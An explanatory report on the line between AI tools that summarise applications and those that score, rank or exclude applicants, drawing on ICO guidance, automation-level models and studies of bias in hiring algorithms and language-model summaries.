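# AI assistance and AI decisions: where organisations draw the line between summarising applications and excluding applicants

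## What does it mean for an AI to assist a decision without making it?

Organisations that receive many applications for jobs, grants, benefits or asylum increasingly use AI tools to read them. Some only extract names, dates and qualifications from a form. Others write a paragraph about each applicant or estimate how well the applicant would do. Many organisations say that these tools may assist with a decision but not make it, and they often allow a tool to summarise an application but not to exclude an applicant. The *decision line* is the written boundary between what an AI tool may do in a decision process and what a person must do.

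Data protection law makes a similar distinction. The *Introduction* to a report on automated hiring by Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes automated decision-making, which has no meaningful human involvement, from decision support, where the algorithm only supports a human decision-maker. Everyday usage is looser. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes automated decision-making as algorithms that help decide what happens to an application, which could also be decision support under the stricter wording. Employers blur the distinction too. The full report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

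### Ten thousand applications for a hundred roles

The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles on its apprentice and graduate schemes. Everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, then takes an assessment of personality traits. Suppose the company replaced that assessment with a CV and a few written answers, which an AI tool read. This would be realistic, since the ICO also found employers using tools to score and rank candidates from CVs and written applications.

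Whatever tool it buys, this company will reject 99 of every 100 applicants. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each application, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, or about 42 forty-hour weeks. So the company is unlikely to read every application with equal care, with or without AI, and anything the tool produces may affect who gets a recruiter's time.

An application goes through roughly ten steps between its arrival and the final email, and an AI tool could produce something at each one.

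| Step | What an AI tool could produce |
|---|---|
| Receive | A log entry; a scanned CV turned into text |
| Check completeness | A note that one answer or certificate is missing |
| Extract facts | Fields for degree, employment dates, languages |
| Summarise | A paragraph on what the applicant has done and written |
| Compare with criteria | Passages that bear on each criterion, or a verdict of "met" or "not met" |
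| Score | A number out of 100, or a colour |
| Rank | A place in an order, say 4,127th |
| Shortlist | A list of people to interview |
| Reject | A proposed rejection, or a changed status in the applicant database |
| Notify | A drafted email, or one already sent |

In practice, some processes skip steps, and a tool can go from a raw CV to a rank without showing anyone the stages in between.

### Summarising, scoring, ranking, filtering

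*Summarising* means producing a shorter account of an application that a person then reads, with no score, rank or recommendation. This excludes an account that nobody reads, and one that ends with "a strong candidate for interview", because that is a recommendation.

*Scoring* gives each applicant a value, and *ranking* gives each a place in an order. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the common "fit score", which algorithms assign by analysing candidates' written applications or skills tests. They use weights that the recruiter has set for features thought to suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful. The ICO treats this as *profiling*, which in data protection law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work.

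*Filtering* means removing applicants from further consideration, or placing them so low that nobody looks at them. The second kind is easy to miss because the software doesn't need a "reject" button to do it. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applicants lack a basic requirement, and the tool ranks the remaining 9,000. The recruiters read from the top and stop at number 600, when they have enough good people. The ranking has now filtered out 8,400 applicants, although nobody chose the cutoff in advance and it may simply have been as far as the recruiters got by the end of the week.

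A cut like that also depends on differences that may mean very little. In *Help Wanted*, a study of hiring algorithms for the American research group Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) warn that scores and ranks can overstate marginal distinctions between similarly qualified candidates. With 9,000 applicants on a 100-point scale, an average of 90 share each point. Applicants 600 and 601 could easily have the same score, and their order would then depend on something like a decimal place or the time of submission.

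Some exclusions involve no scoring. A *static rule* is a fixed condition that a person sets and software applies without evaluation. The ICO found employers opening their process with "kill questions", which candidates can answer only with yes or no, such as whether they have the legal right to work in the UK or hold a required qualification. The regulator does not consider the outcome of such a question a decision for the purposes of automated decision-making. It takes a decision to be a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis, and the software does not analyse the candidate.

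The ICO's line is reasonable but narrow. A static rule does filter applicants, since the 1,000 people who answered "no" are out of the process, including those who misread the question, but the software doesn't evaluate them. If the company replaced the yes-or-no question about a maths qualification with a language model that reads the CV and works out whether a foreign certificate is equivalent, the software would be judging something about the person. The ICO's reasoning would then no longer seem to apply, even if the company still called the step an eligibility check.

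### Four functions instead of one scale

Engineers met a version of this problem long before anyone automated the reading of CVs. An influential early answer was a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. On that scale a system is simply more or less automated. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, asked in addition *what* the machine has taken over, and they distinguished four functions:

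- **information acquisition**, which is sensing and registering data;
- **information analysis**, which is drawing inferences from the data or combining them;
- **decision selection**, which is choosing among alternatives;
- **action implementation**, which is carrying the choice out.

A designer can choose how far to automate each function independently of the others. An air traffic control system might collect and analyse a great deal of data automatically and still leave every instruction to the controller. Saying that a tool "assists but does not decide" means that it automates much of the acquisition and analysis of information but little of the decision selection.

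In the hiring example, receiving applications, checking that they are complete and extracting facts from them are information acquisition. Summarising is mainly information analysis. Shortlisting and rejecting are decision selection, while notifying applicants and changing their status in the database are action implementation. Shortlisting narrows the recruiter's choice, even though it feels much like help. Of the ten levels for decision selection, the first is no assistance, the second is a complete set of alternatives, and at the third the computer narrows the alternatives down to a few. A tool that gives a recruiter 300 names out of 9,000 is working at the third level, however freely the recruiter may choose among the 300.

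Comparing an application with criteria is harder to classify as assistance or decision. Suppose one criterion is "has led a team", and an applicant writes that she ran a repair workshop with four volunteers. A tool that finds this passage and puts it next to the criterion has done information analysis. But if it writes "not met" because the volunteers were not employees, it has decided what the company means by leading a team. If the criterion is essential, it has also decided the application, because a recruiter who accepts "not met" has no decision left to make.

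Scoring is also close to the line between assisting a decision and making it. Parasuraman and his colleagues' model classes combining several variables into one value as information analysis. But they also observed that a system that recommends a course of action, unlike one that only infers, must make explicit or implicit assumptions about the costs and values of the possible outcomes. A fit score contains such assumptions. Giving adaptability twice the weight of resourcefulness, for example, reflects a judgement about what the company wants, and that judgement affects every comparison between two applicants. Although a person set those weights, the ICO does not accept this as meaningful human involvement in the result, because people design and configure the model long before any real decision about a candidate and cannot alter a specific outcome that way.

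Whether a ranking tool assists a decision or makes it depends on how recruiters use the ranking. If they read all 9,000 applications, the ranking only changes the order in which they read them, but if they stop at 600, it has selected which applications they read. A product description therefore cannot show whether the tool assists or decides, because the software and settings can be the same in both cases. The ICO makes a related point that developers may explicitly design a tool to support decisions and then find employers using it to make them.

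Two cases from the ICO show the same thing with the human included. In one, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers, but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated. In the other, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers, and a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and responses, with other material such as CVs to hand, before deciding on each person. There the regulator finds meaningful human involvement. Both tools evaluate candidates and both managers click the button. (Even a recruiter who opens every file may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.)

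The red, amber and green case also shows a limit of the four-function model when it is applied to applications. The model is best suited to an operator supervising a system, and it lends itself to a single rating of how far decision selection is automated. In this case, the same hiring process needs two ratings. The level is low for a green candidate, because the manager weighs the answers and chooses, but close to the top of the scale for a red one. An organisation that wants to use the model honestly has to assign the level per applicant, or at least per group of applicants, because an average over the whole process will hide the applicants it most needs to find, those whose decisions are most automated.

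### Why "a human makes the final decision" does not settle the matter

Carry the example to its end. Of the 600 applicants whose files the recruiters read, they invite 300 to interview, and the company hires 100. The counts are invented, but they add up to the original 10,000:

| What happened | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Out under a static rule | 1,000 |
| Ranked, never read by a person | 8,400 |
| Read and rejected | 300 |
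| Interviewed and rejected | 200 |
| Hired | 100 |

The company can truthfully say that a human made every hiring decision, because that statement covers only the last row, or at most the last three. Nobody read the application in about 95% of the company's 9,900 rejections. The static rule removed 1,000 people, and another 8,400 got no further than the ranking.

Rieke and Bogen describe hiring as usually a series of small decisions that ends in an offer or a rejection. The tools they examined rarely made the decision to hire but often automated rejections, many of them early in the process. Some people are excluded even before the first step in the example, when advertising software shows a vacancy to some people and not to others. An applicant must pass every stage to get an offer, so having a person at the last stage guarantees human judgement only to those who get that far.

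Lawyers face the same difficulty when they apply Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's rule on solely automated decisions, to a process with several stages. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications, all of which appear in the hiring example. Some applicants may get no human input even though the process as a whole has plenty. Early automation can rule out an outcome before any person is involved. Focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. It is unclear whether a step is "significant" because it could exclude someone or only when it does. It is also unclear where the decision happens, which in the example could be when the tool assigns a rank, when the recruiters stop reading, or when somebody presses "reject all remaining". The software made the decision if it happened at the ranking stage, whereas if it happened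 at the last step, a person rejected 8,400 people with one click.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thought the focus on the final decision was perhaps the most significant of the five problems, because it ignores how earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever makes it.

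Automation early in a process can matter even when officials look at every file. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes the "visa streaming" tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020. The tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, using nationality as one factor, and the level determined how closely officers scrutinised the application. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on that defence. The defence may well have described the software accurately, but it did not answer the complaint that two people with similar papers could face different degrees of suspicion because of a classification made before an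 officer opened either file.

One objection is that if everything that influences an outcome counts as deciding it, then the software that sorts the inbox is a decision-maker too, and a decision line that forbids AI from deciding would forbid nearly everything. The older process wasn't a model of careful reading either, and Rieke and Bogen themselves describe human hiring as a poor baseline, long marked by bias. Both points are fair reasons not to treat every use of AI in the ten steps as suspect. But the phrase "final decision" is still inadequate because it leaves out the decisions made earlier in the process. The ICO asks about human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage, and it saw the tension between that demand and the wish for efficiency most clearly when employers were rejecting people. For the example company, this means checking at each of the ten steps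 whether an application can end there and, if so, who, if anyone, has looked at it by then.

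## Why is summarising an application different from excluding the applicant?

A recruiter can still read an application after a tool has summarised it, whereas an excluded application stays in the database with no later step that leads anyone back to it. Most arguments for treating the two differently start from this fact. They concern whether anyone can find a mistake, whether the organisation can learn from it, whether the applicant has a real chance elsewhere, and whether anyone can explain the result. None of these arguments shows that people choose better than software, and there is decent evidence that people often don't.

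### Who would notice the mistake?

The tool might overlook the repair workshop that one applicant ran with four volunteers. If the tool only summarises, a recruiter who opens her application will still find the workshop. Even one who starts with the summary may wonder what she did for those two years and look it up. But if the tool ranks her 4,127th because of the oversight, nothing the recruiters see will reveal it. They read 600 applications, find enough good people and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

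Her case is a *wrongful exclusion*, the rejection of an applicant who would have advanced if somebody had properly assessed the full application. The opposite mistake, overrating an applicant, is much easier to find because an interviewer soon notices it and probably complains. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes the same asymmetry, in which wrongly rejecting qualified candidates at the first screening eliminates them irreversibly, while wrongly advancing others uses up scarce interview time. A company that adjusts its tool in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about applicants it should have rejected, and may keep making the filter stricter.

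Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor who studies hiring, also made the point about unopened files on a podcast by the American news organisation WorkingNation. He said applicants whom screening software rejects are "just being assessed by the AI system."

A summary gives the recruiter a chance to check the original, but a recruiter who never opens it will miss the workshop too. A company could also check the applications it excluded. Reading a random 100 of the 8,400 unread applications would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. But a recruiter can check summaries as part of their ordinary work, whereas somebody has to schedule and pay for a check on exclusions, and that check takes time away from filling this month's vacancies.

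### When automation starts to choose

A recruiter also needs to know the applicants well enough to recognise a mistake. The closest evidence on this comes from aviation and process control, where researchers have tested how automation failures affect operators. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either more automation of the same function or automation of a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

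The experiments measured very different things, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results into ranks. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from −1 to +1, then averaged the values across experiments. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation failed and the operator had to take over (−0.34), and with somewhat poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29).

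They then looked separately at the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting a decision, roughly the boundary between summarising and shortlisting. Both correlations were stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over. Applied to hiring, this would mean that a recruiter who has read and compared hundreds of applications has a better idea of what is missing from a shortlist than one who has only received the shortlist.

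The −0.90 rests on very little data. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people did the main task after a breakdown, and the correlations listed for each experiment suggest that only two of those nine were among the six that crossed the boundary. Onnasch and colleagues also made this comparison after seeing the data. They recorded whether an effect was statistically significant but not how large it was, and most of the participants were students. They did not find a safe amount of automation below the boundary, since each further step seemed to add some risk. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis in a reply to another researcher, doubt that this kind of data can predict performance in complex work at all.

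In the experiments, the automation broke down and the operator had to do the job by hand, but a hiring filter that overlooks a workshop keeps running, so nobody takes over. The meta-analysis gives some support for drawing a line between analysis and selection, but little evidence of how often recruiters would catch a filter's mistakes.

### Rejected applicants leave no outcomes

If the company wants to know how good its filter is, it can track how the people it hired perform, but it cannot see how the people it rejected would have performed. Economists call this the *selective labels* problem. The "labels" are the outcomes used to train or test a model, and they exist only for the people the process selected.

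The size of the gap is clear from Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, who analysed 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs. Converting the study's rounded percentages into people gives approximately this:

| What happened | Applicants | What the company can observe |
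|---|---|---|
| Rejected on the CV | 83,900 | Nothing about how they would have done |
| Interviewed, not hired | 4,300 | How they interviewed, but not how they would have worked |
| Hired | 500 | How they interviewed and how they worked |

The company missed about 840 people if one in 100 of the applicants in the top row would have passed the interviews and taken the job, and about 8,400 if one in ten would have. Its records would look the same in both cases, so even if its new hires were excellent, it could not tell which figure was right.

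This problem can get worse when the company trains a model on such records and lets it choose the next applicants to interview. The next year's records then contain outcomes only for the kind of applicant the model already rates highly. If the model underrates people who learned their trade outside a university, for example, the company will rarely get the evidence it needs to correct the model.

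However, people made all of the rejections in the table. Excluding applicants causes the problem whether a person or a machine does it, so the problem is a better reason to distinguish summarising from excluding than to prefer human recruiters. A tool that only summarises applications removes nobody, so it hides no outcomes.

Several human screeners still leave better evidence than a single filter in one respect. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were more lenient than others. This was arbitrary for the applicants, but it let Li and colleagues study borderline applicants who got an interview from a lenient screener and would have failed with a strict one. If one model with one cutoff replaced all the screeners, everyone just below the cutoff would be rejected, and researchers could no longer make this comparison.

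### Which CVs does a language model choose?

Real hiring records rarely show whom a filter wrongly rejected, so researchers construct cases in which they know that two applicants are equally good. Xu and colleagues did this by comparing two descriptions of the same person. They took 2,245 CVs that people in 24 occupations had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short opening paragraph in which each candidate described themselves, and asked a language model to write a new one from the rest of the CV. They then showed the same model both paragraphs in random order and asked it to choose the stronger one.

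Eight of the nine models chose their own paragraph more often than the human-written one. The researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV, in case the models simply wrote better. The larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%, measured as the gap between how often a model picks its own version and how often it picks the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, which means it would pick its own paragraph over a human one of equal quality about 91 times in 100.

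They also asked 18 people to judge 30 pairs each, without knowing who had written what. In the comparisons with human writing, the three models tested consistently chose their own text, even where the judges thought the human version was better.

To see what this could do to a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated a selection. Each pool held ten CVs, with one human-written and one model-written version for each of five people, and the same model had to choose four finalists. Its own versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The real effect is probably smaller, because applicants in a real pool also differ in what they have done, while every human-written CV in the simulation competed with an otherwise identical copy.

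The experiment was also limited because the models saw only the opening paragraphs and no job description, and developers have since replaced them with newer ones. The larger models showed a stronger preference than the small ones, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models lack it, but confirming that they have it would require testing.

The bias can also be partly fixed. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the bias from 79% to 30% in Meta's LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23% and 30% for all three tested models. The smaller models had shown little preference for their own text, but they may also be worse at judging applicants, and the experiment did not measure how voting affected the quality of the choices.

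A recruiter would have trouble noticing this kind of error, because the shortlist would consist of well-written applications from people with real qualifications. A tool that only summarised the same CVs might make mistakes too, but it would not choose between applicants.

### One model, many employers

A preference like this matters more if many employers use the same model. If a qualified applicant applies to ten companies, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, and it produces the same result for her CV each time, the chance is 30%. Such applicants receive an average of three wrongful rejections each in both cases, but with the shared model three in ten are rejected by every company.

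The ten identical companies are an extreme case, because real employers want different things and set different cutoffs. Human mistakes are not independent either. Recruiters at different companies may share the same prejudices, and Li and colleagues cite a large experiment that found discrimination against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries. There is little direct evidence of how much a shared model adds to this existing correlation. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 60% of Fortune 100 companies worked with a single hiring analytics firm, HireVue. This shows that the market can be concentrated, but not that these companies reject the same people, since they may use different products with different settings.

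Xu and colleagues' results suggest how an applicant who writes her own CV could face the same disadvantage at one employer after another, because many differently branded hiring tools can run on language models from a few developers. If each employer used these models only to summarise applications, the summaries could still all leave out the same fact, but a different reader at each employer would have a chance to ask about it.

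The argument looks different for public bodies. Someone claiming a disability benefit can usually apply to only one agency, so a single wrongful exclusion leaves them with no alternative. An appeal may reverse the exclusion, but only if the applicant knows what to appeal against.

### Static rules exclude qualified people too

Simpler filters also cause these problems. The best-known evidence is *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture by Fuller, Raman and colleagues. It draws on a survey of more than 8,000 people who had trouble finding work or enough of it, and of more than 2,250 executives, in the United States, Britain and Germany.

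More than 90% of the employers used recruiting software to do the first filtering or ranking of candidates. Many of the criteria were crude. Fuller and colleagues describe "negative" filters that exclude an applicant for lacking a degree or having a gap in employment, whatever else the CV contains. A parent who spent a year at home or a nurse who took time off to recover from an illness would fail a rule against gaps, although the rule was presumably meant to screen for skills or reliability.

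Of the employers surveyed, 88% agreed that their process screened out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed that this happened for middle-skilled jobs.

These percentages are shares of employers, so the 88% figure means that 88% of employers believed the software rejected some qualified candidates, not that it rejected 88% of those candidates. An employer could agree whether they had two such candidates in mind or two thousand. Nobody in the survey went back through rejected applications to count the qualified candidates. Accenture also supported the research in kind, and Fuller discloses that he is a paid member of one of its programmes. Still, employers have little reason to exaggerate the failings of their own hiring.

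Being excluded by a simple rule is no better for an applicant than being excluded by a complex model. Either way, nobody opens her file and the company never learns how she would have done. But a company can examine a static rule more easily. Somebody can read the condition "no gap longer than six months", count how many people it removed last year and decide whether to keep it. This is much harder with a model whose low score for the same applicant depends on hundreds of features of her CV. Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing negative filters with "affirmative" ones, which look for the skills and experience the job requires. This should exclude fewer people with unusual careers, although an affirmative filter still excludes anyone whose skills and experience it fails to detect.

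### Can anyone say why?

The last argument for the distinction is that a rejected person is owed reasons that somebody can give. Static rules also do well by this standard. "You told us that you do not hold the required licence" is a proper reason because it is true, it explains the outcome, and the applicant can dispute it if she misread the question.

A ranking offers much less. The company could tell the applicant in 4,127th place that she scored 61 and that the last application anyone read scored 74. This explains her place in the queue but not what her application lacked, which nobody at the company may know. A language model could easily write her a paragraph of reasons, but if it ranked another applicant higher partly because his CV resembled its own prose, a paragraph about "limited leadership experience" would be plausible but would not give the reason for the outcome. Nobody at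 the company could defend that explanation, because nobody there had formed the judgement.

When a tool summarises and a recruiter reads, at least one person has considered the application and can say what she thought of it. She can also change her mind if the applicant points out something she missed, which is much of why having a reason is useful.

People also give bad reasons. Li and colleagues cite research on software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV. Somebody who has rejected several hundred applications at that speed will not remember most of them, and may well make up a reason if asked for one. Li and colleagues also mention an ethnographic study of elite firms in which recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash, though rejection letters probably never gave this as a reason.

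How strong a claim applicants have to an explanation also depends on what is at stake. When 10,000 people apply for 100 roles, an honest recruiter may be able to tell most of them only that others were stronger, and few would think the company had wronged them. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused asylum has a far stronger claim to know why, because that decision is supposed to depend on whether she meets the conditions, not on how she compares with other people.

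### The case for letting the software choose

This report has so far described the problems with exclusion by software but has hardly compared the software with the people it would replace. If recruiters choose badly, keeping them in charge of exclusions does harm, including to applicants. A qualified person whom a tired recruiter rejects after 31 seconds is no better off for having had a human reader. Two studies co-written by the economist Danielle Li make this case with data from real companies.

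Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rated every applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they liked. The study mainly measured success by how long people stayed, because half of them left within 99 days and the companies had paid for weeks of training.

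The test reached different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with it and without it, about 266,000 in total. Those hired with the test stayed roughly 25% longer. The researchers also measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one, and adjusted for the mix of applicants each manager had. Across 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

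If these managers had seen something in an interview that the test missed, the people they picked against the test should have done better than the ones they passed over. Some green and yellow applicants whom managers passed over for a red one got a job there in a later month. Those greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and those yellows about 12% longer. (For greens passed over for yellows, the difference was only 4%, and the estimate was imprecise.) The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work either, because there was no sign that exceptions raised hourly output in the companies that measured it.

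The study does not establish that the companies should have let the test decide. Nobody assigned managers at random to follow the test or overrule it. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The work consisted of a single task done alone, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. Managers also kept the decision throughout, so the 25% gain came from people and a test together.

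The researchers were also able to check whether the test was right about red applicants only because managers had made exceptions and hired some of them. If the companies had automatically rejected every red applicant, there would have been no red hires to follow.

*Hiring as Exploration* is more relevant to exclusion because it studies the CV stage, where the company rejected 95% of its applicants. Li and colleagues built two algorithms and examined whom each would have invited to interview. One used supervised learning to find which characteristics went with being hired among past applicants, then picked the new applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both have a predicted chance of 12%, but the plausible range is 10% to 14% for one and 4% to 20% for the other, this algorithm prefers the second, partly because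 the company will learn more from interviewing her.

| Who selects for interview | Share of those selected whom the company would hire | Black and Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| Learning with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The recruiters did poorly. Among the applicants who were interviewed, those a recruiter was most likely to favour were no more likely to get the job than the rest. Strict screeners did not pick better candidates than lenient screeners did.

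The algorithms' figures are estimates, because the company never used the algorithms. Many of the people they selected had never had an interview, so the researchers inferred their chances from similar applicants who had. That works only if recruiters were not influenced by anything in the applications that was missing from the data. Li and colleagues argue that this is plausible, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information. Two other methods also gave results in the same direction. However, "success" here meant that the company's own interviewers wanted to hire the applicant and that she accepted. If the interviewers were prejudiced, an algorithm that predicted their choices well would reproduce their prejudice. Evidence on how people performed once hired was encouraging, but it covered only a small group and the researchers call it noisy.

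The choice between the two algorithms also matters for where an organisation draws the line. Both would have raised the hiring rate to about three times that of the recruiters, but one would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews and the other would have more than doubled it. Whoever chooses the algorithm when setting up the system is therefore deciding whom the company will take a chance on. That decision affects tens of thousands of applicants at once, so it deserves at least as much attention as any single rejection.

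The two studies are good evidence against the idea that a human screener is automatically a safeguard, but weaker evidence for taking people out of the decision. In one, managers chose every hire, and in the other, people would still have interviewed applicants and voted on offers after the algorithm had run. Neither study covers benefits or asylum, where no limit on places forces anyone to reject most applicants and where a high average success rate does not help an eligible person whom the system turns away.

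The comparison of lenient and strict screeners also suggests a way to use the algorithms without excluding anyone. Borderline applicants whom the uncertainty-seeking algorithm scored highly did better in the interviews than other borderline applicants, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A company could have the algorithm search the recruiters' rejections for people who deserve a second look. But if the company has only 300 interview slots, every applicant it brings back takes a place from somebody else, and a recruiter will still have to decide who loses their place.

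## When does a summary do the work of a filter?

A summary does the work of a filter when a recruiter rejects an applicant because of what the summary contains or leaves out, and would not have done so after reading the application. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a tool summarises the application from the woman who ran a repair workshop with four volunteers, and describes that period as "two years outside paid employment". The description is true, but a recruiter with 200 summaries to read in an afternoon will probably reject her without opening her file, which leaves her no better off than if a ranking had put her in 4,127th place.

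The tool could also mention the workshop in half a sentence after a long account of her school grades, or describe it as "limited leadership experience". It could falsely state that she had been dismissed from a job, or sort her application under the company's selection criteria and leave "team leadership" blank. These errors all do more damage if nobody reads the original application, and organisations usually buy such tools so that people can spend less time reading applications.

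### What goes missing

Omissions may be a bigger problem than invented facts, which get most of the attention. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with only the gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two older models, BART and T5, included for comparison.

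Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original, and found 18 cases, or about one in every 1,600 summaries. The check would not have caught an invented date or event. Omissions were a bigger problem, and in Gemma's summaries they depended on gender. Gemma's summary of one man's notes listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but when the same notes were about a woman, its summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. The gap across all the physical health terms was smaller, about 5%.

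Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of Rickman's measures. Whether a council treats men and women differently could therefore depend on which model its supplier chose. But Rickman did not observe decisions about care, and a social worker who meets the person may correct a misleading summary.

A model can also keep a fact but drop the words that qualify it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, for example because the model had left out the group of patients studied, changed the past tense to the present or turned a finding into a recommendation.

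Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek contained a broad conclusion 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original abstracts did. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When three of the systems summarised full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for expert-written summaries of the same articles.

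Some of these changes are harmless, and counting a change of tense as an error is a strict standard. But a change of tense could matter a great deal in an application for a disability benefit. If a claimant writes "on a good day last month I walked 50 metres" and the summary reads "can walk 50 metres", the tool has turned evidence for her claim into evidence against it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test summaries of applications, so how often this happens in them is unknown.

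News summaries also tend to change the emphasis. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing in summaries by 27 models. Framing is selective emphasis and omission that shape how a reader interprets events. The models' summaries often had more framing than summaries written by people.

### Same CV, different name

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested whether an applicant's apparent race or gender affects a summary of their CV. They added first names typical of Black or white women or men to CVs without names, and gave some CVs clubs, awards and volunteering that fitted the same identity. Six models summarised the CVs: GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers measured how long, readable, positive and subjective each summary was, and how favourably it presented the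 applicant, then tested whether the averages differed between groups.

Changing the gender made almost no difference. Changing the race produced a statistically significant difference in about 17% of the tests for Mixtral 8x7B and in none for Command-R. The highest figure for race was about 20%. This is a share of statistical tests, not of candidates, and differences in either direction counted, so it doesn't support Seshadri and colleagues' interpretation that models could depict 20% of candidates "in less preferable ways". A statistically significant difference between group averages can also be too small for a recruiter to notice in any one summary.

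The effect on ranking was much clearer. Seshadri and colleagues also tested four models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing the race or gender suggested by the name on a top-five CV pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time on average. Swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect. With one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top-five CVs. The ranking models were fragile in general as well as biased. The percentages for ranking and summarising measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

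Seshadri and colleagues' prompt asked for a summary of the CV "and its suitability for the role", so the models were also giving an opinion. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, separated the summary from the opinion. They had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of synthetic CVs, and varied only the applicant's name. The first three sentences had to stick to facts from the CV, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience fitted a real job advertisement. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

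The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name. The fourth sentence usually did too, but it sometimes changed a lot, especially with the three open models. For one chief executive job, Llama's summary described an applicant as having "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under another. Neither phrase is negative, but the second sounds more like a description of somebody who has already done the job.

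Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the scores for the same CV differed by at least two points across eight names, using summaries written by Gemma:

| What the scoring model read | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

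Adding the factual sentences made the scores about as stable as those based on the CV, but the evaluation still had some effect. In the 10% of cases where the wording of the fourth sentence varied most, scores based on the whole summary differed by two points or more about twice as often as scores based on the CV.

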